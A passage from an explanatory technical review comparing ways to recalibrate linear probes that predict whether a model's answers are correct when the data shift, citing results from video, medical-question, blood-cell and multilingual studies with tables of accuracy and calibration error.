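| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

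Across seven tests with base rates between 13% and 29%, a repair using eight videos closed 92.7% of the gap between the probe's original accuracy and the best possible accuracy. But as the last column shows, the repaired probe is only about as accurate as always predicting that the evidence has not arrived. Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the repair mainly prevents the probe from answering too early every time. They don't report ECE after the repair, so its effect on the probabilities is unknown.

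A typical repair used only eight videos, but these contained roughly 750 labelled windows, since OVO-Bench has about 93 scored windows per video. Windows from the same video are not independent evidence, however.

On five other tests, where half the windows contained the evidence, the original cutoff was within 0.8 percentage points of the best one, and the same repair made accuracy slightly worse. This usually happens when a correction is estimated but none is needed, because any error in the estimate can only lower accuracy. Ben-Ami and colleagues take the contrast as support for their base-rate explanation. But these five tests used balanced data like the data used to set up the probes, so the footage and format had probably changed less as well. Ben-Ami and colleagues also point out that a user needs to know the target base rate to tell which situation applies.

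### Poor calibration at a constant base rate

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers to medical questions were correct, using supplied answers rather than the model's own. They paired each of 500 exam questions with one correct and one wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. Half the answers in every training and test set were correct, so the base rate did not change and label shift could not cause any calibration error.

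They trained the probes on the textbook versions and then measured ECE before and after recalibration, averaging over four models:

| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

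The probes are badly calibrated even on textbook questions, where there is no distribution shift. The likely cause is overfitting, since each probe has between 2,304 and 4,096 weights but only about 800 training answers. It can separate those answers almost perfectly by giving scores near 0 or 1, which are far too confident on new questions. The small test samples of about 100 answers also inflate ECE. On the full set of 200 held-out answers, the mean raw ECE is about 0.29.

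Platt scaling helps because it can reduce the slope of the log-odds, which a new intercept can't do. Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the roughly 100 answers available for calibration. This is plausible but may not fully explain the difference, because the two methods were almost equal on textbook questions.

Style also shifted the scores, but not in a consistent direction. The published accuracy and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) imply that the probe for Llama-3-8B gave a score above 0.5 to about 50% of the textbook answers, 75% of the clinical notes and 32% of the casual answers. For Gemma-3-4B, only about 8% of the clinical notes scored above 0.5. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each model and style, so some of this variation may come from the difference in layers.

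In a label-shift estimate, these movements would appear as changes in accuracy. On textbook questions, Llama's probe has a true-positive rate of about 0.74 and a false-positive rate of about 0.26. From these rates, black-box shift estimation (BBSE) would estimate that about 100% of the clinical notes and 13% of the casual answers are correct, although the true share is 50% for both. The Bayes correction with the true base rate would leave the probe's probabilities unchanged.

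Mishra and colleagues also tried training on all four styles. AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook questions. They don't report ECE for these probes, so it is unclear whether mixing styles would improve calibration as much as mixing languages did for Paganelli and colleagues.

### Repairs that use no labels

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, applied a label-shift correction to blood-cell classifiers after the input images had changed. They trained linear classifiers on one dataset to sort white blood cells into five types, using features from 15 image models, and tested them on three other datasets whose images came from different equipment. They resampled each test set to six sets of class frequencies, which gave 18 scenarios.

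BBSE lowered macro-F1, the average F1 over the five cell types, in all 18 scenarios, by a mean of 0.035. Sharma and Tapadiva explain that BBSE corrects for new class frequencies but not for the change in the images. It also relies on the classifier's error rates from the old equipment, which no longer applied.

The result is weaker evidence about calibration, because macro-F1 gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones. Even a perfect correction would assign more of the doubtful cells to the common types, which can lower macro-F1 while making the probabilities more accurate. The study doesn't report ECE for BBSE, so it shows that the correction harmed classification but not how it affected the accuracy of the probabilities.

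Recalibrating on a few labelled target images worked much better. The classifiers' ECE, which covers only the top class as in the work on Jev, was 0.004 on their own dataset and 0.35 on the others. A temperature fitted on the source reduced the ECE on the other datasets only to 0.31, because the classifiers were already calibrated on the source. A temperature fitted on four labelled target images reduced it to 0.165, one fitted on 16 images to 0.10, and one fitted on 64 to 0.08.

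Sharma and Tapadiva also tested an adjustment to the features that needs no labels. Much of the difference between datasets was a shift in each feature's average, so the adjustment subtracts the new average and divides by the new spread. Calculating these over a whole batch lowered macro-F1 in six of the 18 scenarios, because the average also depends on which cell types are common. A version that gives each predicted cell type equal weight raised the average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, but reduced ECE only to 0.29.

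Recentring the activations of a correctness probe would be risky because, for a linear probe, it returns the mean log-odds to its value on the source domain whether or not accuracy has changed. On OVO-Bench, this would have removed some of the evidence probe's error, but the mean score would still have been far above 0.13. On EntityQuestions, the probe of Xi and colleagues gave lower scores because the model was less accurate, so recentring would have ruined the probe's calibration.

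*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) confirms with a more general result that this difficulty is unavoidable. This concurrent study tested probes that predict a vision-language model's errors after the model has had further training. The training mostly shifted all the scores by a constant, and the study recentred them using unlabelled inputs. But it also showed that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

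An update to the model can lower all of a probe's scores either by making the model less accurate or by shifting the activations without affecting accuracy. The unlabelled scores may be identical in both cases, just as they can be under label shift and covariate shift.

Ben-Ami and colleagues give two specific reasons why repairs without labels fail for their probe. BBSE relies on the share of scores above the cutoff, which provides very little information when 99.3% of scores are above it. Temperature scaling can't improve decisions made at a cutoff of 0.5, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

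The first reason applies only to the cutoff they used, and someone could choose a higher one or use EM, which needs no cutoff. But EM would also fail here. Its first estimate of the base rate would be the mean score of 0.94, and because this is above the source rate of 0.69, later rounds would raise the estimate further from the true rate of 0.13. The main problem is that the label-shift assumption does not hold.

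Another approach uses a second predictor in place of labels. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) recalibrates a language model's confidence on unlabelled questions by fitting it to the outputs of a correctness probe. The error of this repair depends on how biased the probe is at each level of confidence, so a probe still calibrated to its old base rate would transfer its bias to the recalibrated confidence. The paper also shows that agreement with an imperfect probe can rank candidate confidence scores in the wrong order, so labels are still needed to decide whether to adopt the repair. The method in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also needs a reference model that is already approximately calibrated, and a small labelled set can help to choose one.

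Apparently no one has published a trial of EM on a language model's correctness probe. The closest work is Iqbal and colleagues' study of typed decision models, in which resampling guaranteed label shift. EM requires reasonably accurate probabilities, and the medical probes would clearly fail that requirement. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the LEIP estimator, say later work rarely mentions the requirement.

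For the English probe of Paganelli and colleagues, EM would probably overcorrect. An average ECE of 0.125 means the mean score must have fallen by at least 0.09 on average, while label shift with a slope of 0.19 predicts a fall of only 0.04. EM would attribute the extra fall to even lower accuracy. It also could not correct the outputs that these probes clip to exactly 0 or 1. Iqbal and colleagues point out the same problem for their own models, where no prior correction can raise an option's probability from zero.

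### What each repair assumes

The repairs need different amounts of grading, and each one works only if something about the probe has stayed the same:

| Repair | Labels from the new domain | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | Label shift, and a probe that is calibrated on its source | No trial on a correctness probe; BBSE, which also assumes label shift, lowered macro-F1 in all 18 blood-cell scenarios |
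| New intercept | Eight videos, or about 750 windows on OVO-Bench | Every log-odds is wrong by the same amount | Closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap for the evidence probe |
| Platt scaling | About 100 answers in the medical study | The correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the old ones | Mean ECE fell from 0.341 to 0.135 |
| Isotonic regression | About 100 answers in the medical study | Higher scores still mean a higher chance of being correct | Mean ECE fell from 0.341 to 0.234 |
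| Mixed-domain training | 210 problems per language, with five answers each | The training mixture covers the new domain | Mean ECE was 0.043, compared with 0.125 for English training |

The Bayes correction also gives a new intercept if the target base rate is known, but the probe's log-odds must be on the correct scale. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) makes this point in a study of speech-recognition and translation models that produce text when there is no message. If an overconfident probe's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the slope needs to be fixed before the intercept is changed.

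The three-score probe shows how the more flexible repairs can handle a shift that no change of base rate explains. In the example where wrong answers start to look confident, the uncorrected probe has an ECE of 0.33. With unlimited grades, the repairs would reduce it to:

| Repair | ECE |
|---|---|
| Bayes correction with the true base rate | 0.14 |
| Intercept fitted to the grades | 0.12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.02 |
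| Isotonic regression | 0.00 |

Isotonic regression does best here only because the number of graded answers is unlimited. With 100 graded answers, chance errors in the share correct at each score would leave it with an ECE of about 0.06 on average. A real probe has many more distinct scores, which makes isotonic regression more prone to fitting noise, so Platt scaling is usually safer with a sample of this size.

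None of these recalibrations will work for a mixture of domains that need different corrections, however many answers someone grades. If half of the questions were in Chinese and half in Swahili, grading more answers would only give a more precise estimate of a compromise between the two corrections, which would be wrong for both languages. Someone has to separate the grades by domain first, or the probe has to learn to tell the domains apart.
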